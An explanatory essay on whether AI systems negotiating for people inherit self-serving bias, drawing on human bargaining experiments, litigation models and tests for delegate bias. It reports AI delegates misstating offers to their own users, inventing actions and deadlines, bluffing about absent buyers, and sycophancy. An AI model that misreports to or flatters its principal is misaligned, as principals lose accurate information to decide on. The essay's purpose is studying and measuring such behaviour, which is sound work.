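# Self-serving bias in AI systems that negotiate on someone's behalf

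## What self-serving bias means for an AI that bargains for someone

Self-serving bias is a systematic shift of judgment toward whatever favours one's own side. In a negotiation, two people can read the same documents and reach different ideas of a fair settlement, each favouring the person who holds it. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed their own experiments and a field study of talks between teachers' unions and school boards, and concluded that the bias is an important cause of failed negotiations. People and firms have since begun to hand some of their bargaining to AI systems, but there is much less direct evidence on whether those systems take on the bias of whoever they work for.

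### A dispute over a late job

In a hypothetical case, a builder refits a shop and finishes six weeks late. The owner withholds the last instalment, $40,000, because the shop lost six weeks of trade. The builder blames the owner, who changed the lighting plan halfway through. Both have the same contract, emails and invoices. Neither wants to spend a month arguing, so each uploads these documents to an AI system, adds an account of what happened, and tells the system to settle the dispute with the other side's system.

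The builder and the owner are the *principals*, the people on whose behalf a negotiator acts. The two AI systems are their *delegates*. Most writers say "agent" instead. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), for example, define AI agents as autonomous software systems that act in digital environments "to achieve goals on behalf of human principals". But "agent" can also mean software that acts for nobody in particular, and the difference matters here. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), a study of how people treat AI players, makes the same distinction, describing an autonomous AI agent separately from an AI delegate for a human.

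If the delegates fail to agree, the builder sues. Suppose a well-informed neutral reader of the file would expect the court to award the builder $24,000, and a trial would cost each side $4,000 in fees it could not recover. The builder then expects to net $20,000 from a trial and should refuse anything less. The owner expects to pay $28,000 in all and should refuse to pay more. (This assumes that both care only about the money and don't mind risk.) Those two figures are their *reservation values*, the worst deal each would accept rather than walk away. Both would prefer any settlement between $20,000 and $28,000, the *bargaining zone*, to a trial. A negotiation that ends without agreement is an *impasse*, which here would cost the two sides a total of $8,000 in fees.

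In many laboratory games, the experimenter fixes what the parties get if they fail to agree. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) put AI delegates through seven bargaining games, mostly sales and divisions of goods, in which both sides got nothing if they ran out of turns. In a legal dispute, however, what the builder gets without a deal depends on what a judge would do, so the builder's reservation value rests on someone's forecast, which could be biased.

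Suppose each delegate's estimate leans toward its own side. From the same file, the builder's delegate predicts an award of $30,000 and the owner's delegate predicts $18,000. The *prediction gap*, meaning the plaintiff side's estimate minus the defendant side's when both come from the same file, is $12,000. On this advice, the builder won't take less than $26,000 and the owner won't pay more than $22,000. There is no longer a bargaining zone, even though the facts, the court and the fees haven't changed and both delegates may be negotiating patiently and in good faith.

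Self-serving bias can shift a negotiator's forecast of the award. It can also shift the *fairness judgment*, the negotiator's private view of what settlement would be fair, as distinct from what the negotiator demands. This judgment can differ from the forecast. The builder's delegate might correctly expect the court to award $24,000 and still think $32,000 would be fair, given who caused the delay.

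*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities or estimates and what actually happens. If a delegate gives its principals a 70 per cent chance of winning in each of a hundred cases, about seventy of them should win. To detect self-serving bias, evaluators have to measure a delegate's errors separately for each side it represents. Suppose a delegate overestimates awards by $6,000 whenever it acts for the claimant and underestimates them by $6,000 whenever it acts for the defendant. If it serves the two equally often, its average error across all cases is zero, even though it has given every principal bad advice.

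*Sycophancy*, an AI model's tendency to agree with or favour its user regardless of the merits, is the most obvious possible explanation for why a delegate might overrate its principal's case. Earlier studies that Pan and colleagues review found that AI assistants put agreeing with a user's beliefs ahead of the truth, and did so more when they could draw on their past exchanges with that user. But sycophancy is different from self-serving bias. The builder's delegate might favour the builder because the builder sounded sure of winning, but it might also do so after reading only the words "you act for the builder", with no opinion from the builder to agree with.

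### Whose "self"?

A plaintiff who overrates her claim is overestimating money she would receive herself. An AI delegate has no money at stake and keeps no share of the settlement, so the bias at issue here favours the principal. The term "self-serving" comes from the human studies and fits a little awkwardly. It does not refer here to a model's preference for its own outputs or for the company that made it, which could exist without a principal.

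An AI delegate may be biased even if it has nothing to gain. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the human bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to the evidence that helps them. Having something to gain may well trigger this in people, but a delegate could weigh evidence unevenly without that motive. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) count sycophancy among the known flaws of current AI agents and add that agents trained to mimic human decisions may also take on human cognitive biases. They offer this as a conjecture about markets of AI agents in general and did not measure such biases in a dispute, but it is enough to keep the question open.

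The principal lives with the result. Courts may come to take the same view, at least in part. In August 2026, the US Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted an order that had blocked an AI shopping agent from Amazon's store. The court reasoned that the agent acts only when its user tells it to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Manchon, 2026, *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*). The ruling concerned access to a website and the case continues, so it doesn't settle who bears the loss from a delegate's bad forecast.

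Two delegates can disagree without either being biased. If the builder mentions a phone call in which the owner agreed to extra time, and the owner leaves it out, the delegates have different evidence and ought to reach different estimates. That is why the prediction gap counts only estimates made from the same file. In real briefings, each delegate hears one side's story. A sensible delegate discounts that story a little and considers what the other party would say about the phone call. A delegate that doesn't do this will repeatedly err in its principal's favour, which counts as self-serving bias. An observer usually can't tell from a single negotiation whether a delegate had better evidence or accepted its principal's account uncritically.

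### Belief, advocacy and bluff

Suppose the builder's delegate writes to the owner's delegate that the claim is worth $30,000. It may have read the file and really expect a court to award that much. It may expect $24,000 and be arguing the builder's case as strongly as the documents allow, which is its job. Or it may go further and claim that the builder will never go below $28,000, when the builder has told it that $22,000 would do. The owner sees only the messages and can't tell which of these is happening.

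The delegate that really expects $30,000 has a skewed private belief. The delegate that expects $24,000 and argues for more is advocating, and the one that invents a floor of $28,000 is bluffing, which means knowingly misstating a fact or a position to gain leverage. A delegate's "belief" here means only the estimate it gives, or acts on, when it has nothing to gain by distorting it.

Advocacy and bluffing are aimed at the owner, and only the skewed belief misleads the builder. Suppose the owner offers $22,000. A delegate that argues hard in public but judges accurately will tell the builder in private that a trial would probably net $20,000, so the offer is better than going to court, though it may be worth pushing for a little more. A delegate that expects an award of $30,000 will advise the builder to reject the offer and sue, which leaves the builder $2,000 worse off on average, even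 though the builder asked for nothing reckless. A bluff can also hurt the builder if the owner calls it or finds out, but a builder who gets honest reports knows about the bluff and can tell the delegate to stop, whereas a builder who gets a skewed forecast doesn't know that anything is wrong.

The skew can sometimes help, because a negotiator who sincerely expects $30,000 may hold out longer and get more. But the builder can get the same firmness by instructing the delegate to be firm, and can relax that instruction when a trial starts to look likely, which isn't possible if the firmness comes from misreading the file.

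A delegate can also misinform its own principal without any skewed belief, by reporting things that did not happen. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a delegate told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Misconduct toward the user, which also includes invented actions and made-up deadlines, occurred in 14.3% of games when a simulated user was present. A principal can catch this kind of false report by reading the transcript, but the transcript does not reveal a skewed forecast.

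So a test for one of these behaviours will generally miss the others.

- **Belief.** Hold the file fixed and change the side. A tester gives the same papers to a delegate for the builder and a delegate for the owner, and asks each in private what the court will award. A useful third reader is a *blind copy*, a fresh instance of the same model that sees the case but not which side is the user's. One pair of answers proves little, since a model's estimates vary from run to run, but a gap that keeps pointing the same way over many cases is hard to explain as noise. The comparison doesn't need a verdict either: if two estimates of the same award differ by $12,000, at least one of them is wrong. The tester needs real outcomes only to find out which.
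- **Advocacy.** Compare what the delegate argues to the other side with what it tells its principal. Here a difference is good news, much as a lawyer's court brief ought to differ from the lawyer's letter of advice. The worrying case is a delegate whose private advice repeats its public pitch. It may believe the pitch or it may be flattering the principal, and swapping the sides while asking for neutral forecasts can help to tell which.
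- **Bluff.** Check each statement against the facts and the principal's instructions. Pan and colleagues had another AI model read the transcripts for such things, and it flagged, for instance, a delegate that threatened to turn to other buyers in a game that had none. They also looked for *preference hardening*, a delegate's presenting of its principal's flexible wish as a fixed demand. A delegate could pass both checks and still overrate its principal's case by $6,000.

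Asking a delegate to explain its forecast is a weak substitute for swapping the sides. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a similar swap with AI models that grade answers. Researchers switched the labels on the answers, so that the same text appeared to be by a human or an AI, or to date from 2025 or 1950. The verdicts shifted systematically with the labels, but the written justifications never mentioned them. Grading answers is different from forecasting a court award, but "your client" is also a label. It might strongly influence a delegate's forecast of the builder's prospects even if the delegate's sober, well-organised explanation shows no sign of it.

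The categories can also blur over a long negotiation. A delegate's own messages usually stay in the text it works from, so when the builder asks for frank advice in the tenth round, the delegate may still be reading the arguments it made for $30,000 in the first. A study would need to measure any effect on the advice at several points in the negotiation, because a single forecast at the start would miss it.

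### What turns on it

By late 2026, AI delegates were handling a lot of routine buying, while people still handled the large deals. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI at scale to negotiate with their suppliers. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies using Amazon's software marketplace can give an agent a budget and decide which purchases need a person's approval. One executive at a compliance firm expected that a person would always be involved in deals of seven figures or more. Anthropic has also tested delegates with its own staff, whose agents traded belongings for them in *Project Deal* (2026) and books in *Project Swap* (2026).

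These are sales and supply contracts. The builder's dispute is harder for a delegate, because its advice depends on a forecast that nobody can look up. A principal thinking of using a delegate in such a dispute first needs to know whether its judgment shifts toward the side it is given when the file stays the same. If it does, the principal needs to know whether the shift causes impasse. A delegate that overrates its case but gives way at the third counteroffer will still settle, though probably on poor terms. If the shift does cause impasse, the remaining question is whether training, design or oversight can remove it without making the delegate less loyal. A perfectly calibrated delegate that worked out the correct $24,000 would still be disloyal if it volunteered the builder's true reservation value to the owner.

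## How being given a side changes what people think is fair

In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis asked people what someone should earn for ten hours of work if another person had earned $25 for doing the same task for seven hours. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, while those who imagined someone else in that position said $30.29. Only the respondent's role differed between the two versions, yet the average wage people considered fair differed by $4.95.

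Two common rules of fairness give different results here. Equal pay gives the ten-hour worker $25, and an equal hourly rate gives $35.71. The people who had "worked" ten hours thought fair pay was almost exactly the hourly-rate amount, while those who had "worked" seven put it about halfway between the two amounts. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) cites this work for the more general finding that people who put in less effort tend to favour equal shares, and people who put in more tend to favour shares in proportion to effort. Because both rules are reasonable, people can favour themselves without making an outrageous claim.

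Messick and Sentis asked about imaginary work, but Van Avermaet had used real money in a 1974 experiment. Each participant filled in a questionnaire, received $7, and divided it with a stranger who had supposedly done the same kind of work. Participants who had worked longer than the stranger and completed more kept $4.68. When the stranger had done more on both counts, participants still kept $3.33, only 17 cents less than half. But nobody had told them to divide the money fairly, so some may have knowingly kept more than they thought was fair. To find out what people think is fair, an experimenter has to ask them directly and give them no reason to distort their answers.

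### Fair wages and long strikes

Thompson and Loewenstein had 42 business students bargain in pairs over wages at a small steel firm, with one student acting for the union and the other for management. Both read the same five-page description of the dispute, then privately wrote down what wage a neutral third party would consider fair. Their course grades depended on how well they bargained compared with others in the same role, not on this private judgment, so they had nothing to gain by skewing it. On average, the union side put the fair wage at $10.61 and the management side at $10.46.

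The students then exchanged written offers without talking. Each exchange counted as a day, and if the offers overlapped, the pair settled at the midpoint. After two days without a deal, a strike began. A strike of *D* days cost the union $50,000 × *D* + $5,000 × *D*² and management $100,000 × *D* + $15,000 × *D*², so each day cost more than the last. After 20 days, management's last offer became the wage.

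The average strike lasted 7.4 days, which cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million. The two sides' average ideas of a fair wage differed by 15 cents, which was worth only $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. On these averages, each side would have done better to accept the wage the other considered fair on the first day than to win its own after a typical strike.

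Pairs that disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes. Each extra ten cents of disagreement went with about 1.4 more strike days. The disagreement explained roughly a quarter of the variation in strike length, which is a lot for one private judgment written down beforehand. But the same equation predicts a 5.4-day strike even for a pair that agreed about the fair wage, so much of the delay had other causes.

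In a larger experiment, the same researchers had 180 people bargain in pairs over teachers' salaries between $24,000 and $26,000. Everyone could see what each salary and each strike day would be worth to both sides, so not knowing the opponent's costs could not explain a strike. Only four of the 90 pairs avoided one. The two sides' fairness judgments differed by an average of $355 in the half of the pairs who gave them before bargaining, and by $170 in the half who gave them afterwards.

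The disagreement people reported before bargaining predicted the length of the strike (correlation 0.50), but the disagreement they reported afterwards hardly did (0.07). This counts against the idea that people fight first and then call whatever they fought for fair, since the later disagreement should then have been the better predictor. Thompson and Loewenstein offer two explanations for why the disagreement shrank after bargaining. Bargaining may have softened the bias, or people who got less than they had hoped for may have persuaded themselves that it was fair.

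### The motorcycle case

These strikes ended in a wage, not a verdict, so the experiments could measure what subjects thought was fair but not what they expected a court to decide. To measure those predictions, Loewenstein, Babcock and two colleagues used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. They cut the testimony down to 27 pages and gave the same pages to subjects on both sides and to a judge, who awarded the motorcyclist $30,560. The subjects knew that the other side had the same file and that a judge had already ruled on it, but they didn't know the amount.

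Before bargaining, each subject guessed the judge's award and wrote down what settlement would be fair. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), a set of lecture notes, lists the payments. The defendant started with $10, and every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus. In a later run, described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), business students played for points toward a course grade instead. The researchers had seen no sign that this made a difference.

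The two sides had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes they submitted sealed offers, and if the offers overlapped, they settled at the midpoint. If not, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied, and by then each side had spent $25,000 on fees. The plaintiff therefore kept $5,560, and the defendant paid $55,560 in all. Both would have been better off with any settlement between those figures in the first five minutes.

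Economic models of litigation already allowed the two sides to disagree about the likely verdict. But in Priest and Klein's influential 1984 model, the errors in their predictions are random, as Landeo (2014) explains in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. A plaintiff is as likely to underestimate the claim's chances as to overestimate them, and some cases go to trial because the plaintiff happens to rate those chances much higher than the defendant does. Under that model, the gap between the two sides' predictions should average zero over many pairs.

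Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, randomly assigned 160 undergraduates and law students to the role of plaintiff or defendant. On average, the plaintiffs predicted an award of $38,953 and the defendants predicted $24,426, a gap of $14,527. The plaintiffs' average was about $8,400 above the judge's actual award, and the defendants' was about $6,100 below it. The average of the two predictions was $31,690, only about $1,100 from the award.

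The students' fairness judgments also favoured their own side, and pairs with more skewed judgments were less likely to settle. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that the students seemed to care more about getting a settlement they considered fair than about maximising their expected payoff, which would make the bias more than a mistaken forecast.

The gap appeared again in later groups. In the 1997 experiment, 26 pairs bargained over the motorcycle case without help correcting their judgments. Their prediction gap averaged $21,783, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle.

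### Learning the side before or after the file

None of this yet shows that the bias causes the impasse. Someone who is stubborn, or who reads and bargains carelessly, might both overrate their case and refuse to give way. Stubbornness or carelessness would then cause both the skewed judgments and the failed talks, so correcting the judgments wouldn't help.

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) varied when people learned their side. One group learned it first, then read the case file, predicted the award, judged what would be fair and negotiated. The other group read the file and made the same two judgments before learning their side, just before the negotiation. Both groups had the same file, fees and payoffs.

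People who learned their side first reached impasse more often. The experimenters decided when each person learned their side, so there was no reason for stubborn or careless people to be concentrated in one group. Greed during bargaining can't explain the result either, because by then everyone in both groups knew their side and had the same money at stake, which gave them the same reasons to push hard, bluff or hold out. The groups differed only in whether people knew their side while they were reading and forming their judgments.

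The group that learned its side late also provides a baseline. Its members predicted the award before they knew which side they would be on. Two of them might still disagree, but only by chance, and the future plaintiff was as likely to have the lower estimate as the higher one.

People in that group could still have revised their estimates when they learned their side. The researchers expected less of this because they thought it was easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Their results support that view. Reading the file impartially first seems to give some protection against bias, at least for the few minutes until the bargaining starts.

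The timing comparison shows that knowing one's side during the reading leads to more impasses, but it doesn't prove that skewed judgments are the reason. People who have known their side for longer may also feel more attached to it or have more arguments ready. Autor notes that in the paper's analysis, the timing of the role no longer seemed to matter once the researchers accounted for differences in people's perceptions. That is what one would expect if the role worked by changing perceptions. It is weaker evidence than the timing comparison, though, because the experimenters could randomly assign the timing but not the beliefs.

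### How a side gets into the judgment

Being given a side could affect people's judgment at several points. They may misperceive the facts. In a 1954 study that Thompson and Loewenstein describe, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same film of a rough football game between their teams. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many infractions by Dartmouth as by Princeton, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each. People may also perceive the facts correctly but later remember mostly the ones that help their side, or remember all of them but give the helpful ones more weight.

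After the bargaining in the salary experiment, Thompson and Loewenstein unexpectedly asked people to list all the facts they could recall for each side. On average, people recalled 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. Those with more lopsided memories also tended to have more lopsided ideas of a fair salary, a link that was statistically clear for the school board's negotiators and weaker for the teachers'. But when people rated the importance of each fact they had recalled, the researchers found no bias toward the raters' own side.

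Research on the motorcycle case emphasizes how people weigh the arguments, as does Babcock and Loewenstein's account of the bias. After negotiating, subjects in the 1995 experiment rated 16 arguments from the file, eight for each side, from 0 to 10 by how much importance a judge would give them. When Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), they found that self-serving weighing of the legal arguments statistically accounted for the whole effect that knowing one's role had on settlement.

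These results may conflict less than they seem to. The salary experiment asked people to rate only the facts they had just remembered. A negotiator for the board who dismissed the teachers' larger classes as trivial while reading may have forgotten them and so not rated them. Thompson and Loewenstein raise this possibility themselves. With a fixed list of 16 arguments, everyone has to rate the unwelcome ones too.

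People rated the list after arguing for one side for up to half an hour. The arguing could have biased their ratings, so the ratings alone can't show that the bias arose during the reading. The experiment on timing largely addresses this problem because it varied what people knew while they read.

A bias that comes only from forgetting evidence might not carry over from people to AI delegates, because a delegate can usually keep the whole file available. A bias in how a reader weighs the evidence could carry over, because a delegate with all 27 pages still has to judge how much each one should count.

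### Why the file has to be ambiguous

All of these mechanisms depend on ambiguity. If a contract set a penalty of $500 for each day of delay and nobody disputed the number of days, the builder and the shop owner would have little room to disagree about what the owner was due. But their actual file doesn't specify how many days of delay the change to the lighting plan excuses, so each side can reach a figure it likes without denying any fact.

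A bargaining experiment that Roth and Murnighan published in 1982 shows this effect in a task with almost no background story. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets, which set each person's chance of winning a prize. When one person's prize was $20, the other's was $5, and both knew it, there were two natural ways to divide the tickets. An even split gave both the same chance of winning. Giving 80 tickets to the person with the $5 prize made their expected winnings equal, at $4 each. People with the $20 prize argued for the even split, and people with the $5 prize argued for getting 80 tickets. Pairs more often failed to agree when the person with the smaller prize knew both prizes than when that person did not.

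Thompson and Loewenstein added the ambiguity themselves by giving half of their salary negotiators a page of background on the dispute. One detail was that the district paid less than others in the state but had opened a free day care centre for teachers' children. A separate group of 28 readers had judged the page neutral overall. Of the pairs without the page, 43 per cent settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 22 per cent of the pairs with it. The page also raised the teachers' idea of a fair salary from $25,122 to $25,273.

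The page of background did not significantly change the board's idea of a fair salary, and it did not directly make strikes longer. Another attempt to vary the complexity gave a confusing result. The researchers expected people to agree most about fairness when a strike cost both sides the same, but the gap between their views was $217 with equal costs, $404 when a strike cost the board more and $164 when it cost the teachers more. The evidence that ambiguity increases the bias is therefore decent but inconsistent. It does count against the common hope that the parties to a dispute will move closer once they have all seen the same documents, because both sides had the same balanced page of background and, if anything, it moved them apart.

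### Why paying for accuracy did not remove the bias

The $1 bonus for a good guess was worth as much as $10,000 in the settlement at the experiment's exchange rate. The subjects also guessed in private, so they could not impress the other side with an inflated figure. Plaintiffs and defendants still gave very different predictions, though they had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

If people had known the likely award and shaded their answers, the bonus for accuracy should have moved those answers back toward the truth. It can do little to correct people who have already discounted the other side's arguments and sincerely believe their own estimate, because they expect that estimate to earn the bonus. In the 1997 experiment, asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case shrank the gap, which suggests that they could see unfavorable evidence once prompted to look for it.

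The bias also appears when accuracy earns more than $1, which may be too little to make people think harder. In *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014), participants acted as prosecutors or defence counsel in a criminal case. After leaving that role, they predicted the court's ruling, with a substantial payment for accuracy. Their predictions still leaned toward the side they had been on. Engel and Glöckner attribute this to coherence effects, in which people come to see the evidence as fitting together in support of the conclusion they already favour.

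This result also bears on whether the bias needs a personal stake. The participants made their predictions after they had finished playing their role, when being wrong could only lose them money. An AI delegate's position is closer to theirs than to that of a plaintiff in the motorcycle case. But they had still taken on the role as people, with whatever pride or wish to win came with it, and the payment could not undo that.

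### How well the effect holds up

The causal argument depends mostly on the timing experiment, so it matters whether the result replicates. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. As before, people who learned their role before reading the file settled less often than people who learned it afterwards. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

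Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, noting that the results went in the same direction as the original. They attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect, and the smaller effect to the tight control of the laboratory. This is plausible, since such a comparison can easily favor "no effect" when a real effect is small. But "successful" is generous, because if tight control shrinks the effect, looser conditions in the original setting may have added to it. Their finding that the weighing of arguments accounted for the whole effect also calls for some caution, because it comes from breaking down an effect that was already weak.

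The replication casts more doubt on the size of the bias's effect on settlement than on the bias itself. A person's estimate of the award can move by thousands of dollars without making a deal impossible, especially when failing to agree costs each side $25,000. The bias also appeared in the wage and salary disputes and in repeated runs of the motorcycle case.

This bias doesn't appear in everyone, though. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), a study from the same year as the original timing experiment, reports over-optimism only among subjects with extensive experience of their assigned role.

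That fits poorly with the motorcycle case, where students with no history on either side showed the bias, and it does not support the idea that experience removes the bias. Anyone who repeats the timing experiment with AI delegates should therefore measure private forecasts as well as settlements, and run enough pairs to detect a much smaller effect on settlement than the one from 1995.

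## How differing views of what is fair lead to impasse

A skewed forecast of the court's award does not by itself prevent a settlement. A trial costs both sides money, so settling can benefit them both even if they disagree somewhat about the likely award.

### How large a prediction gap has to be

Call the plaintiff's estimate of the award *P* and the defendant's estimate *D*, and call their trial costs *c*ₚ and *c*ₔ. As in the builder's dispute, assume that both sides care only about the money and are risk-neutral. The plaintiff's reservation value is then *P* − *c*ₚ and the defendant's is *D* + *c*ₔ. A deal is possible only if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum:

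*P* − *c*ₚ ≤ *D* + *c*ₔ, which rearranges to *P* − *D* ≤ *c*ₚ + *c*ₔ.

The left side of the second inequality is the prediction gap, so a deal is possible only if that gap is no larger than the two sides' combined trial costs. The width of the bargaining zone is those costs minus the gap. Landeo finds this condition for a deal in a 1982 model by the economist Steven Shavell, and it is still the standard starting point in the economics of litigation.

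| Plaintiff's estimate | Defendant's estimate | Trial cost to each side | Plaintiff's minimum | Defendant's maximum | Bargaining zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $25,000 | $8,000 | $37,000 | $33,000 | None |
| $38,000 | $28,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 | $36,000 | $6,000 |
| $38,000 | $28,000 | $4,000 | $34,000 | $32,000 | None |

The estimates affect whether a settlement is possible only through the difference between them. If both sides overestimate the award by $10,000, the range of settlements both would accept moves up by $10,000 but stays just as wide, so they can still settle, though perhaps at a bad figure.

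The last row of the table uses the same estimates as the row above it, but halving the cost of a trial eliminates the zone. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, expects generative AI to have this effect because it makes trial lawyers more productive and therefore cheaper to hire. This theoretical prediction assumes that the two sides' optimism stays the same, though Thompson notes that AI forecasts of verdicts could change it. If the parties do remain as optimistic as before, a bias that was harmless when trials were expensive can start to cause impasses.

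The size of the zone also depends on who pays the legal fees. The table assumes the American rule, under which each side pays its own costs. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Suppose a successful claim is worth $50,000, and the plaintiff sees a 76 per cent chance of winning while the defendant puts that chance at 56 per cent, which gives the same estimates of $38,000 and $28,000 as before. With costs of $8,000 each, Thompson's formula for the English rule gives a zone of $2,800 instead of $6,000. On average, the plaintiff expects to pay 24 per cent of the combined $16,000 and the defendant expects to pay 56 per cent. Together that is only $12,800, so the two sides see less to save by settling. Langlais (2008), in *Asymmetric information, self-serving bias and the pretrial negotiation impasse*, uses a different model and reaches the same ranking, with trials rarest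 under the American rule and most common under the English one.

Under this condition, a zone can also disappear during a negotiation. Settling cannot recover fees the parties have already spent, so only the fees still to come give them a reason to settle. In the 1997 run of the motorcycle case, the prediction gap averaged $21,783, and a pair that never agreed spent $50,000 on fees between them. A pair with the average gap therefore started with a zone of about $28,000. After three failed rounds, they had $20,000 of fees left to avoid, which was less than the gap, so the zone had closed.

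This doesn't explain why such a pair would fail to settle in the first round, when the bargaining zone was widest. A bargaining zone only makes a deal possible. Dickinson notes in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that some economists expect a wide zone to cause more disputes because it leaves more to fight over, although most laboratory evidence suggests the opposite. Something besides the forecasts must stop people from settling when they could.

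### Turning down money that seems unfair

One candidate is that people dislike accepting less than they think is fair. Let *r* be the plaintiff's fallback, the amount a trial would net, and let *f* be the settlement the plaintiff considers fair. Suppose each dollar below *f* costs the plaintiff an extra *a* dollars' worth of displeasure. An offer *s* below *f* is then worth only *s* − *a*(*f* − *s*) to the plaintiff, who accepts it if that is at least *r*. Solving for *s* gives the lowest acceptable offer:

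*s* ≥ (*r* + *a*·*f*) / (1 + *a*).

With *r* = $25,000, *f* = $40,000 and *a* = 0.5, the lowest acceptable offer is $30,000. That offer falls $10,000 short of the fair amount, which causes $5,000 worth of displeasure, so to this plaintiff it is worth exactly as much as the $25,000 fallback. Someone who cared only about money would have taken $25,000. (If the fair amount is below the fallback, the penalty never applies and the minimum is just *r*.)

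Self-serving bias raises the lowest settlement the plaintiff will accept by raising *f*, the settlement the plaintiff considers fair. If *a*, which measures how strongly the plaintiff minds unfairness, is 0.5, a $3,000 increase in *f* raises this minimum by $1,000. As *a* increases, the minimum gets closer to *f*.

The same reasoning applies to a defendant who dislikes paying more than seems fair. Suppose both sides correctly expect an award of $30,000 and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. If they cared only about money, they could settle anywhere from $25,000 to $35,000. But if the plaintiff thinks $40,000 is fair, the defendant thinks $17,000 is fair and both have *a* = 0.5, the plaintiff won't take less than $30,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $29,000. They go to court even though they agree about what the court will do, so a better forecast would not help them settle.

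The formula assumes that the plaintiff does not resent getting $25,000 from a judge in the way they would resent getting it from the other side. If they resented a low net award just as much as a low offer, the resentment would cancel out and the minimum would fall back to $25,000. So fairness causes an impasse here only if people mind *agreeing* to an unfair amount more than having it imposed on them. That seems plausible for people, and it fits the conclusion from the first motorcycle experiment that students cared more about a fair settlement than about their expected payoff, though the experiment did not measure *a*.

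Strong views about fairness need not prevent a deal if each side knows what the other thinks. Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, shows this with a model of the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, each gets a known fallback. In the model, each person's idea of a fair division favours themselves, and both dislike departures from their own idea. A proposer who knows the responder's view offers just enough to be accepted, because that is better than the fallback. Talks break down only when the proposer is "naive" and assumes that the responder shares the proposer's idea of fairness.

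In the example of the $30,000 minimum, a defendant who wrongly thinks the plaintiff considers $31,000 fair will estimate the minimum at $27,000 and offer that, which the plaintiff will refuse. If only one offer is allowed, the case goes to trial, even if the defendant would have paid $30,000. A refusal can show the defendant that the estimate was too low, so naivety should do less damage when there is time for another offer.

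An AI delegate with no feelings about fairness could still fail to settle because it forecasts the trial award incorrectly. A fairness penalty would prevent settlement only if the delegate acted as if unfairness made an offer worse, perhaps because its principal told it to or because it learned to in training. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by giving the delegate the correct expected award and the trial costs. If it still rejects offers that are better than going to trial, something besides the forecast is preventing settlement.

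### Impasse between unbiased parties

Many economists explain failed settlements without assuming bias. In their account, one side knows something the other doesn't, and the less informed side benefits from taking a risk. In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, which Landeo describes, the defendant knows how likely the plaintiff is to win, but the plaintiff doesn't. The plaintiff makes one demand, and the defendant either pays it or goes to trial.

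Suppose a customer sues a restaurant for $100,000 after a fall, and a trial would cost each side $8,000. Half of the restaurants in this position were careless and would lose 70 per cent of trials. The other half were careful and would lose 30 per cent. Only the restaurant knows which kind it is. A careful restaurant will pay up to $38,000 to avoid a trial, and a careless one up to $78,000.

If the customer demands $38,000, every restaurant pays. If the customer demands $78,000, the careless restaurants pay and the careful ones go to trial, where the customer nets $22,000 on average. The higher demand brings in $50,000 on average, so the customer chooses it, and half of the cases go to trial. Each trial wastes $16,000, even though nobody has misjudged anything, including the customer, who correctly put the overall chance of winning at 50 per cent.

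Private information on the plaintiff's side can have a similar effect. In a 1986 model by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, only the plaintiff knows how large the losses were. The defendant has to turn down some high demands, because otherwise every plaintiff would claim large losses. Some of the rejected demands come from plaintiffs whose losses really were large.

A better bargaining procedure can't entirely remove this problem. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an item, when it is uncertain whose value is higher. If taking part is voluntary and no outsider subsidises the sale, no set of bargaining rules produces a sale every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The buyer has a reason to offer less than the item is worth to them, and the seller has a reason to ask for more, which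 sometimes prevents a sale that would have benefited both. For example, if each value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, even the best possible rules produce no sale when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than $25.

Two perfectly calibrated AI delegates would therefore still sometimes fail to agree, so an impasse is not in itself evidence of bias. The motorcycle experiments dealt with this problem by giving both sides the same file and telling them it was the same.

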